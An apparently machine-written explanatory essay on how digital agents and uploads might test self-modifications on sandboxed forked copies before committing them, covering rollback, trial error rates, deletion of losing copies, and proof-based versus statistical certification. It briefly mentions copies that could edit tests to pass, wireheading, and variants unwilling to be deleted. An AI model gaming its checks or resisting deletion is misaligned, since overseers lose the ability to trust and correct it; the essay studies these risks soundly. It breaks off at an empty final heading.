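# Testing self-modifications on forked copies of a digital agent

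## Copying, testing and committing: how the procedure works

A digital agent is an agent that runs as software, such as an AI system or an upload (a hypothetical software mind that closely reproduces a particular human brain). Because such an agent consists entirely of data, the agent or its operator can save, copy, pause and edit it or restore an earlier version, which nobody can do with a living brain. The agent can therefore change itself cautiously by altering a copy, testing the copy, and adopting the change only if the test goes well. Writers on uploads had described this idea by 2010, and since 2025 researchers have built AI agents that apply versions of it to their own code.

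If an agent edits itself in place instead of testing the change on a copy, it has to assess the result using judgment that the change may have damaged. A person who takes a drug that clouds the mind has the same difficulty, but a bad edit to source code does not wear off as the drug does. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a case in which the damage removes even the wish to repair it. An upload that is distressed about its friends dying makes itself believe that they will always be alive. The distress stops, and the upload no longer has any reason to undo the edit. This is usually called wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be reaching its goals when it is not.

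A more mundane version has occurred in experiments. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an agent around a language model (a program that produces text and code) and let it rewrite its own code while that code was running. They ran 100 attempts at self-improvement on a set of multilingual maths problems. In 4 of them the agent stopped unexpectedly, typically because it had altered the module that makes the improvements. Performance fell for a time in 92 attempts, though most runs recovered and only 14 ended below the starting point. Models in 2024 were much weaker than current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. A stronger model would presumably break its self-improvement module less often, but it would be just as unable to repair itself if it did.

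Editing in place also means that while half of the agent's memory system is missing, the agent does its ordinary work badly or cannot do it at all.

### The steps, with an example

Suppose an AI agent has handled a small firm's correspondence for two years. Its memory system saves every exchange as a note and, when a new letter arrives, retrieves the notes with the most similar wording. It now keeps retrieving old prices and addresses. The agent is considering replacing the system and has 100 ideas for a new one, some small (prefer recent notes) and some drastic (replace the notes with a table of facts about each customer), but it cannot tell from the descriptions which will work.

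Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) ran something close to this in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*. They had one AI agent write memory designs as program code, each specifying how an agent represents, stores, retrieves and updates its memories. The agent produced 43 designs over 11 rounds. The researchers plugged each into an otherwise fixed agent and measured how often that agent succeeded at text-based games and simulated household tasks. The designer ran on a stronger model (GPT-5) than the agent that received the designs (GPT-5-nano), so the set-up is nearer to an engineer improving a tool than to an agent redesigning itself. Such a search can produce a wide range of candidates. In *MemEvolve* (2025), a similar project, one of the more cautious variants stores task records at four levels and filters out irrelevant ones at retrieval, while a bolder one breaks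 a single record into skills at nine levels of detail.

Before changing anything, the correspondence agent takes a *snapshot*, a saved state from which someone can later restore it. A snapshot is only useful if it is complete. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages saved states for AI agents and captures running programs along with files, because restoring a file does not restore the program that was using it. The version now in use is the *incumbent*, and every candidate has to beat it.

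The agent then makes 100 copies. A copy made to try out a change is a *fork*, and a fork that carries a particular change is a *variant*. Forking an AI agent's files takes very little time or storage, because the fork and the original can share the same stored files until one of them changes something. In preliminary tests reported in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026), creating such a fork took less than 350 microseconds, regardless of the file system's size.

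Each fork then gets an edit, ideally only one. In the task prompt from *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), every trial copy starts from the same parent and is allowed exactly one focused change. If a fork had both a new memory system and a new way of planning its day, a good result would not show which change to adopt. The prompt also forbids the copies from modifying the tests, presumably because a copy that could do so could pass without improving.

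The variants run in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits a trial copy's effects on the outside world. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), the agent on trial can read the test data folder but not alter it, and can write only to its own working folder. The correspondence agent must also block outgoing mail, or one customer may receive 100 replies to the same letter. So it gives the variants old letters and reads their answers without posting them.

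The *scoring rule* is the measure that determines which variants pass. Xiong and colleagues first let each memory design fill up with experience from one batch of tasks, and averaged its success rate over three runs on a second batch. They then tested the design with the highest average on tasks that had played no part in the choice. Scoring can also be done in stages to save money. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. They first gave each new version 10 tasks, mainly to see whether it could still edit code, and discarded any version that could not. Much the same fault ended Yin and colleagues' worst runs, but here it appears in a copy and leaves the parent unharmed. For uploads, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests checking a copy's loyalties through psychological testing,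 staged situations and direct observation of the software.

To *commit* is to adopt a variant as the new incumbent. The agent can switch over to the winning variant, which hasn't seen the letters that arrived during the trial. Or it can apply the winning edit to the incumbent, which has seen those letters, but nobody has tested that combination. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes a case similar to the second option, in which a digital person sends off a copy to meditate for several years, perhaps at high speed, and takes up meditation too if the copy likes the results.

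The agent deletes the variants it does not adopt, though real systems vary. Zhang and colleagues keep every working version in an archive, and any of them may become the parent of later ones, so there is no single incumbent during the search. Wang's system cancels all sibling branches as soon as one commits. That suits a search for any answer that works, but it would be a poor way to compare 100 memory systems.

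A *false commit* is the adoption of a change that is no better than the incumbent. Since the trial may miss a fault, the agent keeps the old snapshot so that it can return to it after a commit, which is called a *rollback*. A rollback also removes whatever the agent has learned since the snapshot. If the new memory system had run for a month before the fault showed, the correspondence agent would lose a month of letters unless it had stored them elsewhere. Guo and colleagues deal with a related difficulty by keeping a record, separate from the saved states, of what the agent tried after each one and how it turned out, so that a failed attempt can still guide the agent after it goes back. Rollback seems to be rare in research on agents that run for long periods. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on the lasting state of such agents. They call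 rollback the rarest capability and found that the works concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it.

### What a copy reproduces

Copying reproduces the agent's code, memories and *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Copying an upload would also reproduce its character. As Shulman describes it, a copy starts with the motives, loyalties and dispositions of the saved version, though these may change as the copy's experiences diverge.

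Copying the agent does not copy anything outside it. Each of the 100 variants remembers customers who have never dealt with it. If the agent has promised a refund by Friday, all the variants remember making the promise, but there is still only one refund to pay. Ding and colleagues list several kinds of lasting state beyond memory, including open commitments, permissions, credentials, records that several agents share, and effects on the outside world. One of their examples is a revoked access token, the software equivalent of a cancelled key card. A snapshot from March may contain a token that its issuer revoked in June, and restoring the snapshot will not make the token work again.

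Guo and colleagues give an example in which restoring an agent's machine leaves its files inconsistent with the outside world. An agent cleans up a remote database and writes a report of its changes on its own machine. Someone then restores the machine to its earlier state, which erases the report but leaves the changes in the database. Their remedy is to log a compensating action for each outside action, for instance by saving the original contents of a database row so that the system can write them back. In their tests on system and database administration, managing state in this way added 1 to 3 per cent to the time a task took. The remedy works only where the outside service allows an undo, and some effects, such as a customer having read a letter, cannot be undone.

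### Uploads and AI software agents

Most of the theory about this procedure concerns uploads, while the experiments concern AI software agents. Uploads and software agents differ a good deal in what anyone could edit.

Nobody has made an upload yet, and Sotala expects uploads to be harder to modify than AI systems. Engineers can design an AI system to be easy to understand and modify, whereas an upload would inherit the structure of a brain that science may not yet understand. Shulman's proposals don't require understanding that structure. The operator would alter the emulation to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, or leave the software alone and put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of education, then build the next generation from the best performers. He thinks that most of the direct alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and that the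 method would be feasible only if the experimenter could delete the failures and reuse their computing power. Unlike deleting a failed memory module, deleting a failed upload may amount to killing a person, so Shulman's argument concerns groups of copies that are willing to be deleted.

Trials would also need far more computing power. Sotala cites a 2008 estimate that running one upload in real time would most likely take 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations per second. Running 100 variants side by side would take 100 times that.

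An AI software agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness a scaffold and notes that changes to it are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. Most current self-editing happens in the harness. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the parts that such systems now modify: prompts, tools, control flow, memory and the management of context (the text the model has before it at any moment). The memory system in the example belongs to the harness, so the 100 variants can all share one unchanged model.

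An agent that rents its model from a company usually cannot change the weights. Even with full access, direct weight edits still miss related knowledge and can harm general abilities, according to *BaseRSI* (2026). Hebbar and colleagues combined harness edits with weight training, using a model with openly available weights. On a test of choosing the correct criminal charge from 191 in Chinese law, accuracy levelled off at 50.0 per cent with harness edits alone and reached 70.1 per cent when the weights were also trained. The training signal came from runs on the test cases themselves, so some of that gain may not carry over to new cases. The model that decided on the changes was also not the one being changed.

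Zhang and colleagues let their agent rewrite its own tools and workflow. They kept the model's weights fixed, along with the process that maintains the archive and picks which versions to modify next.

### Where opinions divide

Three views of the procedure recur. Some writers hold that trial copies let an agent redesign itself safely and with little disruption, since it risks only a copy and keeps working during the trials. Others think trials are too weak a basis for altering a mind, and want a proof or other certified evidence before the agent commits any change. A third group sees the procedure as evolution moved inside the agent, with *internal selection* (selection among an agent's own variants by a rule the agent applies) replacing natural selection. The three groups disagree mainly on four questions: whether changes that passed their trials hold up afterwards, how many trials a reliable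 decision takes, how far the trials differ from real conditions, and whether competition leaves room for care. The last depends on *external selection* (selection among rival agents by markets, conflict or rates of copying) and on how much *slack* it leaves, meaning how far an agent can fall short of maximal efficiency and still survive.

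## The view that trial copies make self-redesign cheap and safe

People who favour trial copies think they remove most of the danger of modifying one's own mind. A human who wants to think differently has only one brain to experiment on, often cannot undo the result, and has to carry on with ordinary life during the experiment. A digital agent can test changes on copies and adopt only the ones that work.

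Shulman's scheme for educating or altering thousands or millions of copies of an upload is the largest version of this. In a simpler scheme he describes, an operator saves an upload at its most alert, runs a fresh copy of that state for each short task and deletes the copy afterwards. Because people tire, get distracted and sleep, he thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. That gain comes only once, whereas each new generation of improved copies starts from the best result of the last. He expects some improvements to suit only the upload on which the experimenters found them, which limits their value to other uploads but not to an agent that wants to improve itself.

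Sotala extends the idea to any digital mind, whether upload or AI. The mind would try different modifications on copies of itself and delete every copy whose change did harm or made no difference. He concedes that some modifications could cause problems that appear only in the long run, but says the mind could test each copy intensively over an extended period. He suggests the same testing for changes to a mind's motivations, where a mistake could leave it worse at pursuing its original goals. He also mentions formal proof as a less experimental way to check a change.

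In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky argues that a digital person should learn more from a copy's experience than from a stranger's, because the copy starts out almost exactly like the original. Researchers who want to know whether meditation helps can compare people who meditate with people who don't, but the two groups differ in many other ways. They can instead assign people to meditate at random, but this takes many volunteers and a lot of money, and he thinks the results are nearly always hard to interpret. A digital person could send a copy off to meditate. He thinks such experiments could be much smaller and cheaper than today's and still settle more. A digital person could also test itself for prejudice by having copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent race or gender and checking whether they reach different conclusions.

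If one copy meditates for several years and another doesn't, they will also meet different people and have different luck, so a careful agent would have several copies meditate and several not.

### How much risk a trial removes

Suppose an agent has 100 ideas for changing itself, and 30 of them are harmful. Suppose trials reject 90 per cent of the harmful changes and 10 per cent of the good ones. The agent then accepts 3 harmful changes and 63 good ones, so about 4.5 per cent of the changes it adopts are harmful. Without trials, adopting everything would make that 30 per cent. The trials also lead it to reject 7 good changes.

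The same sum is easier to adjust when written as odds. Before the trial the odds of harm are 30 to 70. Harmful changes pass at a rate of 0.1 and good ones at a rate of 0.9, so

odds after the trial = odds before × (0.1 / 0.9) = (30 / 70) × (1 / 9) = 1 / 21,

and odds of 1 to 21 are a probability of 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent. A trial of this quality always divides the odds of harm by nine. Whether that is enough depends on how bad the odds were to begin with, and here Shulman's own expectation that most direct alterations would damage an upload causes trouble for the view. If 95 of 100 alterations are harmful, then 9.5 harmful ones pass on average and only 4.5 good ones, so 68 per cent of what the agent accepts does harm.

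The 30 per cent in the example is invented. The nearest real figures come from companies that test changes to their online services on some users before releasing them to everyone. In slides on how people misread such tests, Kohavi (2022) lists the share of tested changes that succeed at several companies and the share of accepted changes that are false successes. His percentages fit a test that passes 2.5 per cent of the changes that don't help and 80 per cent of those that do. The last column below gives the results for the same companies under the looser trial from the example.

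| Company | Tested changes that help | Accepted changes that don't help, according to Kohavi | The same with the example's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 18% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 39% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 50% |

Kohavi's failures include changes that make no difference, so these rates cover all false commits, and the rate of harmful ones would be lower. An agent's ideas for improving itself may also be better or worse than a product team's ideas for improving a website. Still, people who knew their product well were wrong about most of their ideas, so assuming that 70 per cent of changes are good seems optimistic.

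A supporter of trials would answer that a second trial takes few resources when copies are easy to make. In the case where 95 per cent of changes are harmful, a second trial of the same quality reduces the harmful share of accepted changes from 68 to 19 per cent, and a third reduces it to 2.5 per cent. This works only if the trials' errors are independent. If the correspondence agent never tests its memory systems on customers who have moved house, a system that mishandles new addresses will pass all three trials. These percentages apply to each accepted change, so an agent that keeps changing itself runs the risk again each time.

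### Time and computing power

If each of the 100 trials takes ten days, running them one after another takes 1,000 days, or nearly three years, while running them all at once takes ten. Both use 1,000 copy-days of computing, so an agent that rents its computers pays about the same either way, provided it can rent a hundred times as many at once. The incumbent keeps answering letters throughout. If the agent had edited itself in place, it would have spent the 1,000 days answering customers with one untested memory system after another.

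Real trials overlap less neatly. *Embodied Turing Machines* describes programs for controlling robots that improve through tests of variants, and in the busiest stretch of that work, according to *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), evaluations of 12 tasks ran in parallel and finished in 17 per cent of the time they would have taken in sequence. Twelve equal evaluations with nothing to hold them up would have needed about 8 per cent. A parallel batch takes as long as its slowest member, and some steps may have to wait for others. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for the effect of such waiting. If a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed up the whole by a factor of

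1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *n*).

If 1 per cent of the work in the 100 trials had to happen in sequence, the trials would take about 20 days instead of 10. If 10 per cent did, they would take 109 days. The sequential work would probably include comparing the results and combining the winners.

Variants tested at the same time also cannot build on each other, a drawback that the arithmetic leaves out. An agent that tests changes one after another can adopt the first good one and try the next on top of it. If it starts one hundred variants together from the same parent, it ends up with one winner, or several that it has to combine. Working in rounds, as Xiong and colleagues did in their search for memory designs, is a compromise. Ten rounds of ten variants use the same 1,000 copy-days, take 100 days, and let up to ten changes accumulate.

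Copies can also run faster than the original. Karnofsky suggests that computers might speed up digital people by thousands or even millions of times. At a thousand times normal speed, a copy could complete three years of meditation in about 26 hours. The extra speed helps only when the copy's whole environment is software that can run just as fast. A copy that corresponds with real customers must wait for their replies.

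### What the incumbent learns in the meantime

After ten days the incumbent has dealt with new customers, complaints and changes of address that the winning variant has never seen. The agent would lose that experience by switching to the winner, but applying the winning change to the incumbent would be an untested edit, which the agent set up the trial to avoid.

For a software agent this may be a small problem. The memory system is program code, and the agent can save the letters in a log for the winner to read before it takes over. If the winner reads ten times as fast as letters arrive, it catches up in a little over a day. A supporter can add that every variant goes on learning after the commit anyway. Ten days later the winner will have ten days of experience that no trial covered, and a change that stops working after so little new experience was not worth adopting. Ten more days add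 about 1.4 per cent to the correspondence agent's two years of letters.

Wang avoids the problem by freezing the parent, which makes its state read-only while forks exist. The system can then apply a successful fork's changes without conflict. That suits short tasks, but if the correspondence agent froze itself for ten days, it could not keep working during the trial.

*RSIAgent* (2026) describes a different arrangement, for software agents that explore unfamiliar environments. Several agents gather experience in parallel, then take turns adding their lessons to one shared memory. Each agent discards the changes it made to its own copy while working, receives the current shared version, and writes its lessons into that, revising older entries that they contradict. The next batch of work starts only when all the updates are in. No update is lost, but by Amdahl's law the sequential updates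 limit the speedup from running agents in parallel, and the method depends on the lessons being notes that an agent can compare and rewrite.

Changes to the harness are harder to combine. *EvolveNet* (2026) deals with a harness that many users share, where each user's copy improves through that user's own work. According to the paper, replacing the shared version with one successful specialist can lose abilities that other copies had developed, and an edit that helps with one kind of work may impair another. Its remedy is a server that combines the separate edits into an updated shared harness. In the robot project, developers merged updates one at a time, each behind a setting that stayed off by default, so that a change for one task would not disturb the others. Overall success rose at every merge, from 66.5 to 70.24 per cent. That is encouraging, because the developers measured the combination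 as well as the separate changes. But robot tasks are easier to separate than the habits of a mind. A memory system serves everything the correspondence agent does, so nobody could switch it on for invoices alone without running two systems side by side.

An upload would be the hardest case. Suppose a copy spends ten days on an intensive course and comes back a better negotiator. The course has presumably altered connections in many parts of the emulated brain, and nobody may know which of them carry the skill, so there is no separate edit to move into the original. Karnofsky's meditation example avoids this problem because the original learns from the copy only that meditation worked. The original no longer risks wasting several years on something useless, but it still has to spend those years meditating. It could speed itself up too, though Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an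 early essay on an economy of uploads, points out that the rest of the world would seem sluggish to a fast upload. The original may also not get the same benefit, because it has changed slightly since the copy was made.

Sotala suggests two ways to make transfer easier. To the extent that skills are modular, a mind that had mastered one could package it and share it with other minds. Minds might also connect so closely that they more or less merge. Hanson expects merging to come late, because he thinks people can build uploads while knowing little about how the brain works as a whole, and merging distinct copies would require much more of that knowledge. So when uploads first become possible, the choice may be between losing what the incumbent has learned and repeating the change from the beginning.

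### Whether copies would accept deletion

Trials save computing power in the long run only if the 99 losing variants stop running when the trial ends. Otherwise the agent permanently needs a hundred times its former computing power, and the next round multiplies that by a hundred again. Stopping the losing variants of a memory module raises no difficulty. For uploads, Shulman expects large-scale trials to come from what he calls *superorganisms*, groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

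An operator could pause and store the losing copies instead of deleting them, which would free the processors just as well. But a copy that nobody ever restarts may be no better off than a deleted one.

Shulman gives several reasons why an upload might accept its own deletion, the most philosophical of which comes from Derek Parfit. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is Relation R rather than personal identity. Relation R consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and overlapping chains of them. Someone who agrees can think that a person loses little or nothing that matters if their memories and character continue elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy somewhere else. More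 than a third of the faculty surveyed thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

Shulman acknowledges an important difference between the teletransporter and a trial. The person who steps out of the machine remembers everything up to the moment of departure. A losing variant has no such successor, only a sibling, the winner, which shares its past up to the fork and remembers nothing of the loser's ten days. To cover siblings, Shulman turns to views that emphasize psychological similarity. On those views, deleting an upload and running a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a drunken evening. Hanson made the same comparison in 1994 about copies that run out of money and lose their hardware. It is fairly persuasive for an evening, but less so for the long trials that Sotala wants as a check on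 slow-acting harms, since a variant that has lived for two years has much more to lose.

Other people might take a narrower view of identity and still agree. Shulman imagines a soldier who would give her life for her country, and who might do so many times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might endorse being replaced by an upload that will do more good. Even an upload that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make them care about one another. If A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, A will usually get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about each other. So A would be willing to use Shulman's educational experiments to strengthen that attitude before copying itself.

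In a blog post on Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that he thinks uploads could get most of the gains Shulman describes through property rights, contracts and trade, without any special devotion. Before making a copy, an upload can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. Hanson compares this to farmers, who for centuries faced starvation if their land yielded too little. Uploads would come disproportionately from people who accept such terms more peacefully, but he thinks this takes much less selection than loyalty to a superorganism. Uploads would need property rights anyway to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and he sees little extra cost in applying those rights among copies of the same person.

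If Hanson's terms were applied to a trial, each variant might get ten days of computing and a one in a hundred chance of becoming the incumbent. These terms are worse than the farmer's, because a variant shut in a sandbox cannot support itself and depends entirely on how it compares with the others. Someone would also have to enforce the contract against a variant that changed its mind partway through, though Shulman's copies need less enforcement because they want to comply.

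Neither arrangement deals fully with the fact that a trial changes the copies. The upload agrees to the terms before the edit. An edit that affects fear, attachment or ambition may leave the variant unwilling to stop, yet bound by an agreement it would no longer make. The experimenter could treat this as one more failed result and delete the variant. But the copies deleted against their will would then be the ones that had come to value their lives more.

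Hanson also doubts that strong shared values are as easy to achieve as Shulman supposes. In nature and in human organisations, he notes, values are closely aligned within one brain or one team and much less so across a species or a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Genetic and cultural evolution have long pushed people towards loyalty to their teams, so he expects that pushing further would sacrifice something else, perhaps mental agility. Shulman would limit drift by deleting each copy after a short time and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. This is hard to reconcile with Sotala's answer to harms that emerge slowly, which is to keep the copies running longer.

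Hanson also thinks brief copies of one central upload would innovate much less. Copies that take on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge all the adaptations into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist for it. The same problem arises when an agent chooses among trial copies. Suppose one variant of the correspondence agent handles complaints best, another handles invoices best, and a third has the highest average. If the agent commits the third and deletes the rest, it loses the best handling of both complaints and invoices. Hanson grants that many workers would be copies of the same highly trained upload, and that this would make it somewhat easier for them to cooperate, but he denies that it would lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

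Karnofsky suggests a gentler ending for the losing copies, in which they retire to a pleasant virtual life and run very slowly, so that they use little computing power. In a dialogue from his *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, a temporary copy wakes up to learn that it has to write half of a work report and then stop existing. It protests that it had wanted to make a copy and never meant to be one. The original compares the ending to a night's sleep, then offers retirement at slow speed, and finally offers to let the copy stay at normal speed if neither of them ever makes a temporary copy again. If an agent relies on trials, one copy's refusal settled on those terms would end the procedure.

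If retired copies run at a thousandth of normal speed, and if computing use is proportional to speed, 99 of them use about a tenth as much computing as one mind at full speed. An agent that held such a trial every ten days for three years would be running nearly 11,000 retired copies, which would use as much computing as about 11 minds at full speed. That amount is manageable, but it grows with every round.

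If copies had legal rights, trials could require far more computing. In one scenario in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, copies have their own rights and owe their creators nothing, so a copy could decline to take part. Anyone who makes a copy must also guarantee it a reasonably long life if it wants one, for instance until 100 years after its biological original was born. These rules are meant to prevent server owners from experimenting on copies of anyone they like. If the original is 40 years old and all 99 losing copies choose to go on living at normal speed, the agent must provide them with 5,940 years of computing, after a trial that used less than three years.

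## The view that a change needs proof or certified evidence

The small risk that remains after each trial adds up over many changes. In the example from the previous section, about 4.5 per cent of the accepted changes (one in 22) did harm. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* accepted changes is harmful is

1 − (21 / 22)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which comes to 37 per cent for 10 changes, 90 per cent for 50 and 99 per cent for 100.

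More testing of the same kind delays the problem. Two more independent trials would cut the harmful share of accepted changes to about one in 1,700. The chance that at least one of 50 accepted changes is harmful would then fall to 3 per cent, but after 1,000 accepted changes it would be 44 per cent.

How much this matters depends on what the harmful change damages. If the correspondence agent adopts a poor memory system, it will probably notice the complaints and undo the change. But a change can also damage the judgment the agent uses to assess later changes, or remove its wish to undo anything, as when Sotala's upload makes itself believe its friends will always be alive. Some writers therefore want a proof that each change is an improvement before the agent commits it. Others would accept statistical evidence, provided it limits the total risk across all the agent's changes.

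### The case for proof

Yudkowsky (2006) argued for proof in a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He thinks an AI that can edit its own source code need not want to change its goals, just as he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. He worries that the AI could make a mistake. Engineers who design a chip with 155 million transistors cannot patch it after manufacture, so they prove the design correct, with people guiding the proof and a machine checking it. A machine-checked formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, whereas a person checking ten billion steps would probably miss an error. With the 50 tested changes, by contrast, the risk grows with every step.

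When Yudkowsky wrote, neither people nor theorem-proving programs could prove a whole chip correct alone. He suggests that an AI might be able to invent large designs as people do and check them as reliably as a machine. It could then make a great many changes to itself while its goals stayed knowably the same.

Such a proof would cover what the agent is trying to do, not how events turn out. Nobody can prove that a chess program will beat a particular grandmaster, but someone who inspects the program may be able to show that it searches for winning positions and will still do so after a planned rewrite.

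The chip analogy has two weaknesses. A chip proof checks a design against a written specification, but nobody has specified what a trained AI agent wants, let alone what an upload wants, precisely enough to state in a theorem. Unlike a chip, a digital agent can also usually go back to a snapshot. This makes the argument for proof much less urgent for ordinary changes, though not for a change that would stop the agent from wanting to go back.

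An agent without proofs could also make fewer changes. At the example's rate, if it accepted five changes over its lifetime, there would be a 21 per cent chance that at least one was harmful. Many people might accept that risk for a memory aid but not for a change to their character.

### Gödel machines

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the most complete design for self-improvement by proof. A Gödel machine is a program with one part that deals with the world, for instance by controlling a robot, and another that searches for proofs. The machine starts with *axioms*, statements it takes as given, which describe its hardware, its initial code, its assumptions about its environment, and its *utility function*, a formula for how good an outcome is. The utility function also counts the time and computing that the machine uses, including the time it takes to search for proofs.

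The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code together with attempted proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only once it has proved a statement of this form:

utility of switching to the new code now > utility of continuing with the present code.

Continuing with the present code includes continuing to search, so a proof that a rewrite is better than continuing also shows that it is better than waiting for whatever else the search might find. The machine therefore does not accept a small gain that would prevent a better one later. Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal in this sense. The comparison also covers the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, because those affect utility too. In principle, this prevents errors from accumulating, because the fiftieth proved change is as well founded as the first if the axioms are true and consistent.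 A proved change can still turn out badly through bad luck, since utility here usually means expected utility.

Some of these proofs would be easy, because the machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine in the proof searcher and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install, a short argument may be enough. In Schmidhuber's other easy example, the machine can earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. If the axioms include this fact, the machine can quickly prove that it should stop a long set-up phase and start pressing.

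The correspondence agent's new memory system is a much harder case. A proof would need axioms about the letters that customers will write, and would have to show how a language model with billions of weights will answer them given one set of notes instead of another. Nobody has an accurate enough mathematical model of the customers or the language model, and a proof from a false axiom about either would establish nothing about real letters. Randomness is not the obstacle, because Schmidhuber's axioms can state probabilities.

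Schmidhuber acknowledges a more general limit. Kurt Gödel, for whom the machine is named, showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some real improvements. A machine with limited time must also ignore those it cannot prove in time. Schmidhuber says this should not worry anyone, because humans cannot do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. That seems wrong about engineering. Kohavi's companies regularly improve their services with changes that nobody could prove useful, and they test the changes to find out which ones help.

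Logic also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that will itself make proofs. *Tiling agents*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this theory developed, uses *tiling* for an agent that creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which creates another, and so on. The original agent would like to prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true. By a result called Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only for those X that it already proves. So an agent cannot prove that everything a successor concludes from the same axioms will be true. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

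In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities, although he gave no positive result based on this. They sketch some such results for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its present situation. The obstacle may therefore be surmountable, but these results concern idealised reasoners, and no one could yet apply them to a trained model.

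### Statistical certificates

Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* takes part of its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces the proofs with test scores. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025, substantially revised in September 2026), Wu, Yin and colleagues look for a standard between proofs and test scores. Their agent may commit a change only with a *certificate*, a statistical test result that shows improvement on a stated measure and has a known chance of being wrong.

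They separate the search for a good variant from the decision to adopt it. In the first stage, which they call screening, the agent may try as many variants as it likes on development data and choose whichever looks best. It then freezes both the chosen variant and the incumbent, along with the scoring rule and the method of drawing test cases, and compares the two versions on fresh cases. Fresh cases matter because the best score in a large group is partly due to luck. If all 100 of the correspondence agent's memory systems were equally good, and their trial scores followed a bell curve, the top one would still typically score about two and a half standard deviations above the average, an advantage that would vanish on new letters.

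One of their certificates works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and, on each case, stakes a fifth of the current total on the variant beating the incumbent. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the variant is no better than the incumbent, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40. The tester can therefore look at the results at any time and stop as soon as the total reaches 40. A variant that won every comparison would reach that total after 21 cases.

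That limits the error of a single test. To limit it over the agent's life, Wu and colleagues set a total error budget δ, say 5 per cent, and divide it among all the confirmation tests that the agent will ever start. One of their schedules gives test number *k* the share

α<sub>*k*</sub> = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)].

With a budget of 5 per cent, the first test is allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of error, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. Over an infinite series of tests, the shares add up to exactly δ, because 1 / [*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1) and everything except the first term cancels. A test uses up its share even if the variant fails, and the agent has to record the share as used before it sees any results.

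The theorem is that the probability of ever making a false commit is then at most δ. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the variant in test *k* is no better than the incumbent. The test accepts it with probability at most α<sub>*k*</sub>, whatever happened earlier, so the probability of a false commit at that test is at most α<sub>*k*</sub> on average. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound. So

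P(any false commit) ≤ α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ δ.

Unlike the calculation with repeated trials, the proof holds even if the tests' errors depend on one another. It also holds if the agent uses everything it learned from earlier tests to design the next variant. It requires each test to be valid given that history, for the kind of case the tester has declared. A certificate therefore wouldn't catch the mishandled addresses in the earlier example if no test letter came from a customer who had moved house.

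If the utility measure stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change is also an improvement and the agent never gets worse on that measure. But an agent that refuses every change also satisfies the theorem. Wu and colleagues point out that their certificate doesn't bound catastrophic losses or guarantee progress, and that it doesn't compare the agent's entire future under each choice the way Schmidhuber's proof would.

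### The evaluator that the agent may not edit

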